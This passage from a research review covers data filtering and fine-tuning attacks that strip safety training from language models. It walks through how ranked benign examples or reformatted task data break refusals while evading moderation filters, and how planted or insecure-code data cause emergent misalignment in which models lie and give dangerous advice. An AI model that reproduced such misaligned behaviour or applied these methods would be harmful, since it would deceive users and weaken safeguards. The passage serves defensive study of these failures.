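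The original 100 highest-ranked Alpaca examples also have little effect on the safety of some newer models. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang and colleagues trained their three newer models on these examples, again with LoRA. The models' average harmfulness scores on AdvBench ranged from 1.04 to 1.59 out of 5, compared with 1.00 to 1.13 after training on ordinary Alpaca examples.

Guo and colleagues found that even their lowest-ranked examples did serious damage. They reasonably conclude that examples whose gradients conflict with safety are enough to break a model's refusals, but that a model can lose its refusals without them. A filter that removed every such example might therefore still leave a developer with an unsafe model.

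### Removing the top of the list, or keeping it

A developer who wants to keep a model's refusals can rank a dataset, remove the highest-scoring examples and train on the rest. Someone who wants to destroy the refusals can use the same ranking and train on only the highest-scoring examples. Those examples contain no harmful text for a content filter to find.

He and colleagues acknowledged this risk. They tested only models that were already available in a version without safety training, so that their work would give an attacker nothing new. They also planned to release only part of the harmful reference set and have anyone who wanted the rest contact them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues give a similar warning about a score they developed.

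The attacker has an easier task than the developer because about 100 well-chosen examples can be enough for an attack, so only the very top of the ranking has to be right. A developer usually wants to keep most of a dataset, so the ranking has to identify nearly all the examples that do damage.

The 2024 experiments fine-tuned models on small selections and full datasets, but did not test what a developer would do, which is to remove the highest-ranked examples and train on the rest. Zhang and colleagues later tested this with the 2024 score. They took 10,000 examples from each dataset, removed the riskiest fifth and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on what was left. On DirectHarm4, a set of plainly worded harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 61.8% to 52.0% for Alpaca and from 80.5% to 71.5% for Dolly. These figures are not directly comparable with those for Llama 2 because the models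 and training methods differ. Still, the ranking worked far better for selecting damaging data in 2024 than for removing it in this later test.

### SafeTulu

Reddy and colleagues set out to make gradient filtering practical for very large datasets such as Tulu 3, whose 939,343 examples cover conversation, maths, programming, several languages and refusals of harmful requests. Computing and storing a full gradient for each example would take too much time and memory.

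To save effort, they computed the gradients with Qwen3 0.6B, a very small open-weight model, and only for its last four blocks of layers. They then compressed the gradients to 64 numbers per layer. Unlike He and colleagues, they used the whole response, not just its first ten tokens.

For comparison, they computed gradients for 43,469 unsafe responses from SafeRLHF, a publicly available safety dataset, and grouped similar ones into clusters. They scored each Tulu 3 example by how closely its gradient matched the nearest cluster, then removed the highest-scoring 20%, about 188,000 examples.

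Scoring took about an hour on eight H100 processors. Zhang and colleagues needed 3.5 hours to score 10,000 examples with the 2024 method on a single L40, a less powerful processor. At that speed, scoring Tulu 3 would take about two weeks. Some of the difference comes from the hardware and from the size of Zhang's scoring model, which had eight billion parameters.

Reddy and colleagues compared SafeTulu with four alternatives: all of Tulu 3, Tulu 3 with a random 20% removed, Tulu 3 without the 20% that a language model judged least safe, and Tulu 3 with 20% removed using the 2024 score. They trained each model three times on each version.

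The main safety test used GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of characters to add to a harmful request so that the model is more likely to comply. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Model | All of Tulu 3 | Random 20% removed | Judge's worst 20% removed | Top 20% by the 2024 score removed | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
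| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

The researchers report a fall of "up to 22%". This is the relative fall for the Qwen model, whose rate fell by 10.7 percentage points. The larger Llama model had a bigger relative fall, about 40%, but this was only 4.7 points, and removing examples at random was enough to lower the rate by 2 points.

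SafeTulu also gave the lowest rates on ActorBreaker, an attack that leads a model towards a harmful request over several turns of conversation, though the improvements were smaller, between 3.0 and 6.7 points. Both tests use attacks designed to defeat refusals, so they don't show how often the models comply with plain harmful requests. The results also don't include the models' rates before fine-tuning, so readers can't tell how much of the loss in safety the filter prevented.

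The effect on capability seems to be small. Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.5% on GSM8K after training on SafeTulu, compared with 68.5% after training on the full dataset, and it scored slightly higher on a harder maths test and on medical questions. The filter probably caused little of the Qwen model's larger apparent gains, such as a rise from 37.2% to 46.1% on a test of following instructions. That model reached 45.2% when data was removed at random instead, and its results with the full dataset varied widely between runs.

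The results from the three small models provide less evidence about whether filtering reduces ability. These models scored near the level of guessing on the medical questions, whichever data they had trained on, so their scores had little room to fall.

A filter could also lower attack success by making a model refuse too much. Reddy and colleagues checked this with harmless requests that sound risky. The refusal rate fell slightly for three models and rose by 1.6 points for Olmo, so excessive refusal doesn't explain the safety gains.

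Surprisingly, the filter removed about 40% of WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, twice the overall rate, even though these parts of Tulu 3 are meant to teach safe behaviour. At least some of the removed examples were plain refusals. This is probably because the score measures only how closely an example matches unsafe responses, not how closely it matches refusals. An example about a harmful subject may therefore score high even if its answer is a refusal, much as example B matched both kinds of answer in the toy model.

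SafeTulu omits the 2024 subtraction, yet it outperformed the 2024 score in every row of the table. The two methods also differ in how much of each response they use and how they group the reference examples, so this comparison can't isolate the subtraction's effect. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested that effect more directly by removing the comparison with safe behaviour from their own score. The score still separated the riskiest examples from the safest but no longer ranked those in between correctly.

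The loss of safety examples may also explain why removing more data eventually stopped helping. With Llama 3.2 1B, the attack success rate fell from 38.0% to 33.7% when Reddy and colleagues used the gradient filter to remove 10% of Tulu 3, and to 30.3% when they removed 20%, but it rose to 39.0% when they removed 40%. The language-model judge did best at 10%, with a rate of 35.0%, so comparing the methods only at 20% understates how well the judge can do. The gradient filter still does better when each method uses its best setting.

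The examples the filter removed included more failed attempts to run code, more simple programming tasks and more arithmetic word problems than the examples it kept. The researchers suggest that direct answers might teach a general habit of complying, but stress that they have not shown that these features cause harm.

Other studies found different patterns. The 2024 filter's highest-ranked examples included many maths problems, whereas the SafeTulu filter removed only 7.9% of NuminaMath, one of Tulu 3's maths collections. Zhang and colleagues found that risky examples tended to have longer answers, but the examples SafeTulu removed were clearly shorter in about half of Tulu 3's major parts. Developers can't yet replace these scores with a simple rule for recognising dangerous data.

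### DataShield and the attacker it did not test

Zhang and colleagues state a different purpose for DataShield, their filter that uses activations instead of gradients. In the introduction, they describe companies that fine-tune models on customers' data, and they warn that weakened safety could help malicious people with phishing, disinformation or biological weapons. But they tested filtering only on Alpaca and Dolly.

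On those datasets, it clearly outperformed the gradient ranking. Removing the riskiest fifth of each 10,000-example sample lowered Llama 3.1's attack success rate on DirectHarm4 from 61.8% to 32.5% for Alpaca and from 80.5% to 47.0% for Dolly. The original model's rate was 11.0%, so filtering prevented much of the damage but far from all of it.

The Dolly results for the other two models warrant some caution because two rows of Llama 3 figures are repeated exactly in the Qwen2.5 results, one of them under a different method's name. This looks like a copying error, and it affects the figures the researchers compared DataShield against.

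These experiments support DataShield as a tool for honest developers, but they don't test it against malicious customers. Nobody chose data to get a low score, so the link between score and damage might not hold when someone tries to break it. Nobody changed a dataset and resubmitted it either, as a real attacker could.

The filter also removed a fifth of every dataset, regardless of its contents. If a customer uploaded only harmful examples, four-fifths of them would remain, and Qi and colleagues had shown in 2023 that ten could be enough to undo a model's safety training. The filter has no false positive rate for whole datasets, because it never decides whether a dataset is acceptable. Wang and colleagues gave another reason for caution in October 2026, when they found that harmful and harmless data can cause the same shift in a model from refusing requests to complying with them.

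### Who has the access these filters need

All these filters need access to a model's internals, but customers of a closed service can only upload data and send requests to the finished model. Zhang and colleagues list filtering without such access as a problem for future research.

Computing power is less of an obstacle. DataShield scored 10,000 examples in half an hour on one L40 GPU. It also needs reference examples, but only 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal.

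*GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter designed for providers to run on their customers' behalf. It scores each example by estimating whether training on it would make the model less likely to begin its reply to a harmful request the way refusals usually begin. Scoring a dataset takes about as much compute as one pass of fine-tuning over it.

Under this procedure, the provider first fine-tunes the model on all the customer's data and tests its safety. If the model passes, the customer receives it and the filter never runs, so most honest customers would lose nothing. If it fails, the provider removes the highest-scoring examples, trains again and checks both safety and performance on the customer's task. The provider rejects the job if several rounds don't produce an acceptable model.

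Hu and colleagues report attack success rates below 6% with this method. They assume that the safety test is reliable and exclude attacks that hide harmful behaviour from it. This assumption is reasonable for honest customers, but malicious customers have a strong incentive to evade the test.

### Whether scores carry over to another model

A customer of a closed service would have to use scores computed with an open-weight model. He and colleagues thought their method might help people without access to weights, and they tested how well it transfers between models. They ranked the examples in Alpaca with Llama-2-7b-Chat and trained other models on the 100 highest-ranked examples.

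| Model trained | 100 random examples | 100 highest-ranked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (the scoring model) | 13.0% | 66.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 28.8% | 61.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.9% | 43.3% |
| Gemma 7B | 34.2% | 48.8% |

The highest-ranked examples did more damage than random ones in every model, but the gap was 53.5 points in the scoring model and only 14.6 in Gemma. The test also covered only the dangerous end of the ranking, while an honest customer needs to know whether the examples at the other end are safe.

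Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested the whole range with a different score. They trained one copy of a model on harmful data and another to be safer, and recorded how the weights moved in each case. An example scores high if training on it would move the weights more in the harmful direction than in the safe one.

Scores from Llama 3.1 8B correctly ranked data by risk for Qwen3 8B. Attacks succeeded 42.6% of the time after training on the riskiest set and 1.6% after training on the safest. Scores from Qwen3 8B also worked for a model four times its size, so a developer could score data with a small model before training a large one.

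In the other direction, Qwen's scores ranked the training sets for Llama in the right order, but Llama still answered 28.0% of harmful requests after training on the set ranked safest. When the safest set was chosen using Llama's own scores, the rate never exceeded 13.8%. Borrowed scores may therefore identify the safer examples correctly and still leave a customer with a model that answers many harmful requests.

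SafeTulu is more encouraging, since scores from one tiny Qwen model helped Llama and Olmo models, including one about 13 times its size. Reddy and colleagues found no such consistency in their insecure-code test. When the harmful responses came from Mistral, Qwen's gradients ranked the secure examples as more dangerous than the insecure ones. The researchers suggest that the link in that test is less direct, and so more specific to each model.

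All the models in these transfer tests have open weights, so the evidence for closed models is indirect. A customer who uses scores computed with another model could check them by fine-tuning twice, with and without the highest-scoring examples, and comparing how often the two models refuse harmful requests. This requires no access to weights, but the customer must pay for a second fine-tuning job.

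## The same task datasets used by honest and malicious customers

Alpaca and Dolly contain open-ended instructions, but many customers bring data for a narrower task in which every question has one correct answer, such as a multiple-choice exam. In *Do as I Do (Safely)*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) used seven public datasets of this kind to test whether honest customers would get a harmful model by accident, and whether malicious customers could get one on purpose without a filter flagging the data.

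### One dataset, two customers

Honest customers want the highest score on their task, so the researchers gave them the format that each dataset's creators or the model's developer recommend. Malicious customers need data that a provider's filter will accept, so for them the researchers changed only the presentation of the same task data. They tried three changes on each dataset.

Most experiments used Llama-2-7b-Chat, trained with LoRA for one pass over the data. The main test was AdvBench, which the paper calls Harmful Instructions. A classifier judged the answers, and a human annotator agreed with it on 92.5% of a sample of 120. The original model's attack success rate was 0%.

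| Dataset | Task | Honest version | Most damaging malicious version |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | True-or-false questions | 0% | 19.8% |
| BoolQ with explanations | True-or-false questions | 0% | 22.7% |
| GSM8K | School maths | 0% | 45.4% |
| HellaSwag | Sentence completion | 0% | 84.4% |
| MMLU | General knowledge, multiple choice | 0% | 51.9% |
| OpenBookQA | Sentence completion | 0% | 34.2% |
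| PIQA | Sentence completion | 0% | 79.8% |
| WinoGrande | Sentence completion | 0% | 63.3% |

On a second set of harmful questions, the original model's rate was 19%. Honest training lowered it to 14–18%, while the worst malicious version of each dataset raised it to 49–81%.

The researchers repeated the PIQA test on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's paid service. The honest customer's model answered one of AdvBench's 520 requests, and the malicious customers' models answered between 28.3% and 56.0% of them.

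Most of the malicious models also improved at their official task. The most harmful GSM8K model solved 22.5% of new maths problems, compared with 19.1% before training and 30.0% for the honest model. A provider that checked only for this improvement would usually have found nothing wrong.

### What the toxicity filter flagged

Eiras and colleagues ran every version of the data through OpenAI's Moderation API. It flagged at most 0.14% of the examples in any honest version and at most 0.61% in any malicious one. The API flagged a larger share of the honest HellaSwag data than of some malicious datasets, so no cut-off would have separated honest customers from malicious ones.

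For honest customers, the filter had no damage to prevent. Deleting the flagged examples would have removed very little of their data (about ten of PIQA's 16,113 examples) and would not have improved their results on this test. Malicious customers' fine-tuning did a lot of damage, but the filter did not detect the cause because a toxicity classifier rates content, and the content was equally harmless in both cases.

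It is less certain why honest training did so little damage. A plausible reason is that answers such as "B" or "72" teach a model little about how to respond to free-form requests, whereas every Alpaca example trains it to fulfil one. The researchers contrast their 0% with the 16.1% that Llama 2 reached after training on Alpaca in the 2023 experiment, but the 16.1% comes from a different test. On AdvBench the rate was 5.2%, so the gap between the two kinds of data is smaller than this comparison suggests.

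The failure also applies only to toxicity screening. Eiras and colleagues describe their malicious datasets as demonstrations and think a check on the data's structure could well detect them, but did not test one.

### Refusals in the customer's own format

The researchers propose a form of safety data mixing called Paraphrase, rather than a better filter. The provider starts with an ordinary set of harmful requests and refusals. It gives a second language model four examples of the customer's data and has that model rewrite each safety example in the same format and style, keeping the refusal. The provider then adds the rewritten examples to the customer's fine-tuning data.

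The reason for rewriting is that a model can learn to behave differently in different formats. If all the refusals look like ordinary chat and none of the customer's data does, the model may keep refusing in ordinary chat but start complying in the customer's format. A malicious customer can then make requests in that format.

Eiras and colleagues compared this method with adding the same safety data unchanged and with adding only the 100 longest safety examples. In each case, safety data made up half the mix. The table gives AdvBench rates for the most damaging malicious version under each defence.

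| Dataset | No safety data | Unchanged | Longest examples | Matched to the customer's format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 84.4% | 63.5% | 68.5% | 0.2% |
| MMLU | 51.9% | 13.1% | 5.6% | 0.2% |
| PIQA | 79.8% | 77.1% | 72.9% | 0.2% |

The paper's summary gives a rate under 1% for the new method and 5–84% for the baselines. The 84% is for a model with no safety data, but the new method's advantage over the other two kinds of safety data is still very large. The advantage also holds with smaller amounts of data. On PIQA, a mix with 1% matched data usually brought the rate below 5%, while the other methods could not get the worst case below 40% with any amount up to half.

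Like other safety data mixing, this method doesn't require the provider to judge anyone's intent. The provider adds refusals in the customer's own format to every job, although honest customers hardly need them. It rejects no jobs, so there are no false positives in the usual sense. Honest customers do lose some accuracy, which fell from 93.6% to 91.9% on HellaSwag and from 81.2% to 80.6% on PIQA. The models also tended to refuse harmless requests that sound risky more often than models trained with other safety data, though less often than the original Llama 2. The provider must rewrite its safety data for every job, and the researchers warn that customers might design data to mislead the model that does the rewriting.

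Later studies support the idea of matching more clearly than this procedure. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) trained models on 10,000 harmless instructions in a single style, such as requests for poems or legal documents, and tested them with harmful requests in the same style. After training on legal documents, the attack success rate of Llama 3.1 8B rose by 56.7 percentage points. It rose by 9.6 points when ordinary safety examples were added, and the Paraphrase method did little better, with a rise of 8.6. Xiao and colleagues' own method, which put the style directly into just 50 safety examples, left the rate 8.6 points lower than before training.

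*DataRx* reports a test of Paraphrase on honest task data, with one safety example for every hundred task examples. Rewritten safety examples beat random ones in every combination of model and safety collection. With the noisy BeaverTails collection, though, rewriting only undid the harm done by the safety data themselves. Llama 3's average rate was 20.2% without safety data, 59.2% with random BeaverTails examples and 20.5% with rewritten ones. Neither study used data from a malicious customer, so the only evidence that the method stops attacks comes from Eiras and colleagues.

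### When structured tasks do weaken refusals

Eiras and colleagues answer their question about accidents with a plain "no". *DataRx* challenges that answer with tests of three models on seven tasks at two learning rates, theirs and one ten times higher. Even at the lower rate, Mistral 7B, whose safety training was already weak, became substantially less safe. At the higher rate, the damage grew in all three models and on most tasks. The table gives the attack success rates at the higher learning rate, averaged over three tests.

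| Task | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 31.0% | 15.6% | 90.3% |
| Harder maths (MATH) | 15.5% | 21.1% | 84.3% |
| Sentence completion (HellaSwag) | 21.4% | 20.5% | 75.6% |
| Commonsense reasoning (WinoGrande) | 16.5% | 21.1% | 77.1% |
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | 14.9% | 17.5% | 74.6% |
| Programming (Magicoder) | 28.5% | 20.7% | 81.9% |
| English–Chinese translation (DocBlocks) | 14.0% | 16.9% | 67.5% |

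*DataRx* gives starting rates for only one of the three tests, DirectHarm4: 12.8% for Llama 3, 9.5% for Qwen2.5 and 65.5% for Mistral. So the exact size of each rise is unclear, and Llama 3 may have lost very little safety on translation.

The type of task is a poor predictor of how much damage fine-tuning does. School maths did the most damage to Llama 3 and Mistral but the least to Qwen2.5, while translation did relatively little damage to any of them. The choice of model mattered far more, since Mistral's best result is more than twice as high as the worst result for either of the others.

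Honest customers have a reason to pick the higher learning rate, because it usually gave better accuracy on the task. The results of Eiras and colleagues suggest that some of their honest models had barely learned their tasks. On WinoGrande, where each question has two options, the honest model got 52.0% right, close to guessing. The newer models in *DataRx* got between 83% and 85%. A customer unhappy with 52% would probably train harder, and the 0% attack success rate is weak evidence of how safe the resulting model would be.

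Results on GSM8K vary widely between studies. Eiras and colleagues trained Llama 2 on the whole dataset and measured 0%, while He and colleagues trained all the weights of the same model on 100 random examples and measured 41.0%. *RefusalGuard* reports that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B became substantially less safe after LoRA training on GSM8K. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports higher attack success rates for Llama 2 and Mistral after training on GSM8K, film reviews or code. Fraser and colleagues point out that researchers usually run such experiments only once, with fixed settings, and have rarely explored the effect of the learning rate.

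General safety tests can also miss an accident that is specific to the customer's field. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a credit-risk assistant fine-tuned on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general tests fell by only 4 points, but when testers pressed it to break fair-lending rules, it never refused, and 96% of its answers cited protected characteristics such as sex or religion to justify a decision. This is a single case, but a test like AdvBench would probably have missed the problem, so a lender would need to write its own test.

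### Features of the data that might predict damage

In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) looked for simple measurements of a dataset that could predict, before training, how much it would damage a model's safety. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on each of six datasets, stopping each run when the loss fell to the same level, and then tested the models with three automated attacks. The original model's average attack success rate was 18.8%. It rose to 20.0% after training on engineering questions, 20.4% after Alpaca, and 21.7% after either legal or cybersecurity data. Two openly harmful datasets raised it to 42.5% and 61.7%.

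The rises for the honest datasets are very small. The rates move in steps of 1.25 points, which suggests the test had 80 requests. If so, the 2.9-point rise for legal data is seven extra successes in 240 attempts.

Across the six datasets, the attack success rate was higher when answers were longer, when prompts and answers were more toxic, and when prompts were more negative in tone. It was lower when answers used more varied wording. Pandey and colleagues suggest that developers could use such features to filter data in fields like cybersecurity.

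The evidence for that is thin, because the two openly harmful datasets probably produce most of the pattern. The legal data had shorter answers than Alpaca, and its prompts and answers were less toxic, yet it raised the rate slightly more. The researchers also appear to have counted each dataset once for each attack, since the reported significance levels match 18 data points. This makes the correlations look more certain than six datasets allow. The researchers argue that the features work by shifting the model's activations during training, but the datasets differ in subject, size and style at once, so it is hard to attribute the effect to any one feature. These measurements can help tell harmful data from harmless data, but they haven't yet been shown to tell a risky honest dataset from a safe one.

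### Learning rate and batch size

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, kept the data fixed and changed how they trained. With commonly used settings, Llama 2 answered 16.0% of the harmful AdvBench requests after training on Dolly. They then tuned the learning rate, the batch size and the number of batches whose gradients they combined before each step. The best settings reduced the rate to 4.6% and raised the model's MT-Bench score from 4.46 to 4.89. On Alpaca, the rate fell from 18.5% to 8.1%, but the MT-Bench score also fell slightly.

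Small batches give noisy gradients, and a high learning rate magnifies the noise, so the weights can end up far from where safety training left them. Kim and colleagues found that models whose weights had moved further tended to answer harmful requests more often. When they added random noise to the weights of a safe model, it stopped refusing well before it lost its general ability.

No data filter removes this cause, because the same examples do much more damage with some training settings than with others. A developer who filters carefully but trains too aggressively may still lose the model's refusals. The data also matter. With the usual settings, training on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another set of everyday instructions, left Llama 2's rate at 0%.

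Better settings reduced harmful answers but did not eliminate them. Qwen2.5 3B still answered 13.3% of the AdvBench requests after training on Dolly, down from 63.5%. On WildJailbreak, whose harmful requests use tricks to get past refusals, Llama 2's rate fell only from 57.5% to 48.9%. Kim and colleagues trained only on open-ended instructions. On the structured tasks in *DataRx*, a gentler learning rate usually meant lower accuracy, so customers with such tasks may have to give up some performance to keep their model safe.

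Searching for good settings takes many training runs, so Kim and colleagues also tried keeping a running average of the weights:

$$\bar\theta_t = \beta\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta_t.$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the model after step $t$, and $\beta$ sets how much of the previous average to keep. Averaging with $\beta = 0.25$ reduced the Dolly rate to 2.7% without any safety data. They attribute this to the average retaining some of the original model. That is puzzling, because under this formula the original weights make up less than one millionth of the average after ten steps.

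On a hosted service, the provider can set safe default settings for every customer, which may also hinder some attackers. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned on the disguised examples from the 2023 experiment, the attack success rate was 45.8% with the usual settings and 0% with the best ones. People who fine-tune an open-weight model choose their own settings, so careful developers can protect themselves by choosing safe ones, but attackers can train more aggressively.

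## Honest developers with contaminated data

Careful training settings can't protect developers from contaminated data, which contain harmful or flawed examples the developers don't know about. A contractor may have delivered code full of security holes, or abusive messages may have slipped into a collection of customer conversations. The contamination may be unintentional, or an outsider may have planted the examples. In both cases, the developer wants the filter to work.

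### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each paired with an answer containing a security vulnerability that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. The trained model wrote insecure code, as expected. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

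The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (*Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026) point out that the original figure of 20% came from eight questions the researchers had selected for showing interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but had the users ask for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control made the models broadly misaligned. The researchers reasoned that giving someone vulnerable code on request doesn't imply bad intentions, while giving it to an unsuspecting user does. A filter therefore has to read the requests as well as the answers to tell the harmful dataset from the educational one.

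The educational version now looks less safe than it did before. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on it, and the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When they added classroom wording like that in the training data, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. GPT-4o showed hardly any such effect, and the rate stayed near zero for GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code.

Other models are less prone to the problem. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open-weight models twice each, and only the two largest instruction-tuned ones, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned both times. But size isn't a reliable guide, since *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the original effect was also pronounced in a Qwen coding model with 32 billion parameters. The type of bad data matters too. Reckless medical advice made all 12 models give worse answers on the study's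 alignment test, which includes questions about safety and harm.

Stopping training early often prevented the broader misbehaviour. In five of the seven runs where insecure code had caused it, an earlier version of the model had learned at least 90% of the task without becoming misaligned. But the task was writing insecure code, so a developer who had bought a bad dataset would still have a coding assistant that gave users vulnerable programs. Early stopping therefore doesn't replace finding the bad examples.

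### How much bad data it takes

Real datasets are more likely to be partly bad than wholly bad. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different shares of bad answers. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but with code it appeared only when 75% of the examples were insecure. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o became markedly less safe and less competent with only 10% incorrect data. Scoring may partly explain the difference, because Wang and colleagues used a stricter definition of misalignment than the original study of emergent misalignment.

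Subtle errors did slightly more damage than obvious ones in these experiments. A developer who checks data by reading a sample may therefore miss errors that are at least as harmful as the ones they catch.

Tests with ordinary questions can also miss the damage. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and harmless conversations. On the usual questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. When they told the model to format its answers as Python strings, the rate was 22.3% with just 20% insecure code, and some misalignment remained with 5% insecure code. A company that sells a coding assistant would therefore be more likely to see the bad behaviour in the product's normal use than in a general safety test.

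Training on good data afterwards repairs most of the damage. Wang and colleagues needed only about 120 secure coding examples to bring a misaligned GPT-4o almost back to normal on their test. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, after training on 10,000 harmless conversations, the model still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time under the coding instructions, about ten times the rate without them. That rate is low, but a developer who can find the bad examples before training has less damage to repair and less risk that some will remain.

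Wang and colleagues also found an earlier warning sign inside the model, a pattern of activations associated with morally dubious characters, which they call a toxic persona. This pattern became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad and the misalignment score was still zero. They argue that emergent misalignment occurs because the model learned to imitate such characters from its original training text, and fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the whole character along with the specific fault.

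### Tracing misbehaviour back to the code

If training on insecure code pushes a model towards broader misbehaviour, the gradients for insecure code might resemble those for the misbehaviour. Reddy and colleagues found this resemblance in a Qwen model and a Mistral model that other researchers had already fine-tuned on the insecure code. They repeated the comparison with the original versions of both models.

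Their measure of how well the scores separate insecure from secure code is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. If $s$ is an example's average similarity to the gradients of the misaligned answers, then, ignoring ties,

$$\text{AUC} = P\big(s(\text{insecure}) > s(\text{secure})\big)$$

for one insecure and one secure example drawn at random. Suppose two insecure examples score 0.9 and 0.4 and two secure ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The insecure example has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every insecure example outscores every secure one.

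| Model | AUC before training on insecure code | AUC afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |

The right-hand column shows that the link is strong in Mistral and weak in Qwen. A developer filtering data before training would have only the models in the left-hand column, where the Qwen scores are barely better than chance and the Mistral scores are slightly below it. Removing Mistral's highest-scoring examples would therefore tend to remove secure code. The method also needs examples of the misbehaviour, which in this test came from models that the bad data had already damaged.

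It makes more sense as a way to investigate a model that has gone wrong. A developer who notices strange answers could identify the examples most likely to have caused them, delete those and train again from the original model. An AUC of 0.865 would help with this, but only partly. Suppose 300 of 6,000 examples are insecure, and the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. A cut-off that catches half of the insecure examples would also remove about 340 secure ones. Most developers could do without those, but 150 insecure examples would remain.

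Reddy and colleagues didn't retrain the models without the suspicious code. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) reports retraining tests on narrow harmful datasets and finds that filtering by estimated influence can substantially weaken emergent misalignment. A plain harmfulness score, which needs no access to the model's internals, also identified examples that mattered. Developers with suspect data may therefore be better off trying an ordinary content check first, provided that it looks for the right fault, which in code means security flaws rather than offensive language.

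### Harmful examples in users' conversations

Companies often want to train a chatbot on real conversations, and some of those will contain hate speech, misinformation or requests for help with crimes. In *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Choi, Du and Li (2024) designed a filter for such datasets when nobody has labelled the harmful examples.

The filter represents each example by a list of the model's activations, $z_i$, and subtracts the average over the dataset. It then finds the direction $v$ along which the examples vary most, and scores each one by

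$$s_i = (z_i \cdot v)^2.$$

The method assumes that harmful examples lie unusually far from the average, so that the main direction of variation points towards them. The filter removes every example whose score exceeds a threshold. The training data need no labels, but Choi and colleagues used 100 labelled examples to set this threshold.

The assumption could easily fail. In a company's data, the largest difference between conversations might be their language or subject. Squaring also discards the sign, so a harmless example far out on the opposite side gets the same high score as a harmful one. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) adds further doubt, since it found that harmful and helpful prompts occupy overlapping regions of activation space. Zhang and colleagues, however, found the two clearly separable in Llama 3, so separability may depend on the model and on how researchers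 measure it.

Choi and colleagues tested the filter by fine-tuning Llama 2 and Vicuna, both now old, on 3,000 question-and-answer pairs, of which 10% to 30% were harmful. They used a moderation model to classify the fine-tuned models' answers. When 25% of the data was harmful, 39.9% of Llama 2's answers were harmful without filtering and 28.8% with it. Removing the same number of examples at random lowered the share only to 37.9%, so most of the improvement came from choosing which examples to remove.

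Detection was mediocre, with an AUC of 0.69 at 30% contamination. The filter caught 59% of the harmful examples, and 46% of what it removed was harmless. Yet the resulting model gave slightly fewer harmful answers (29.6%) than one trained on only the examples labelled harmless (32.0%). Choi and colleagues infer that some examples labelled harmless also weaken safety and that the filter removed them. That is possible, but the filter also left less data to train on, and removing data at random had lowered the rate of harmful answers from 40.9% to 37.5%.

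In this study, asking a language model whether each example was harmful worked worse than random selection. That was probably due more to the model used as the judge than to the approach, since GPT-4 had flagged all 100 openly harmful examples in the 2023 experiment. A developer with this problem today has good reason to compare a current language model with the activation score on a few hundred hand-labelled conversations.

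### Examples planted by a contributor

When an outsider has planted examples in a dataset, the share of bad data is a poor measure of the danger. Reddy and colleagues cite evidence that the number of planted examples needed to compromise a model stays nearly constant as the dataset grows. If 100 are enough, they make up 1% of a dataset of 10,000 examples but only 0.01% of a dataset of a million. Thresholds such as 10% or 25% come from experiments with ordinary bad answers, so staying below them doesn't show that a dataset is safe from planted examples.

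Reddy and colleagues also explain why existing detectors may miss this sort of contamination. Some detectors look for a cluster of examples that share a target label, and others for a trigger phrase tied to a fixed response. Insecure code like that used by Betley and colleagues has neither, and the behaviour it causes appears outside programming. Wang and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately use incorrect data that looks innocent, although Betley and colleagues did not design their dataset as an attack.

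But the contributor has less control than a malicious customer. The developer decides which contributions to accept, what to mix them with, which model to train, and how to train it. Contributors may never learn whether their examples passed the filter, and they usually can't keep resubmitting a rejected dataset until it passes.

### Traits passed on through harmless data

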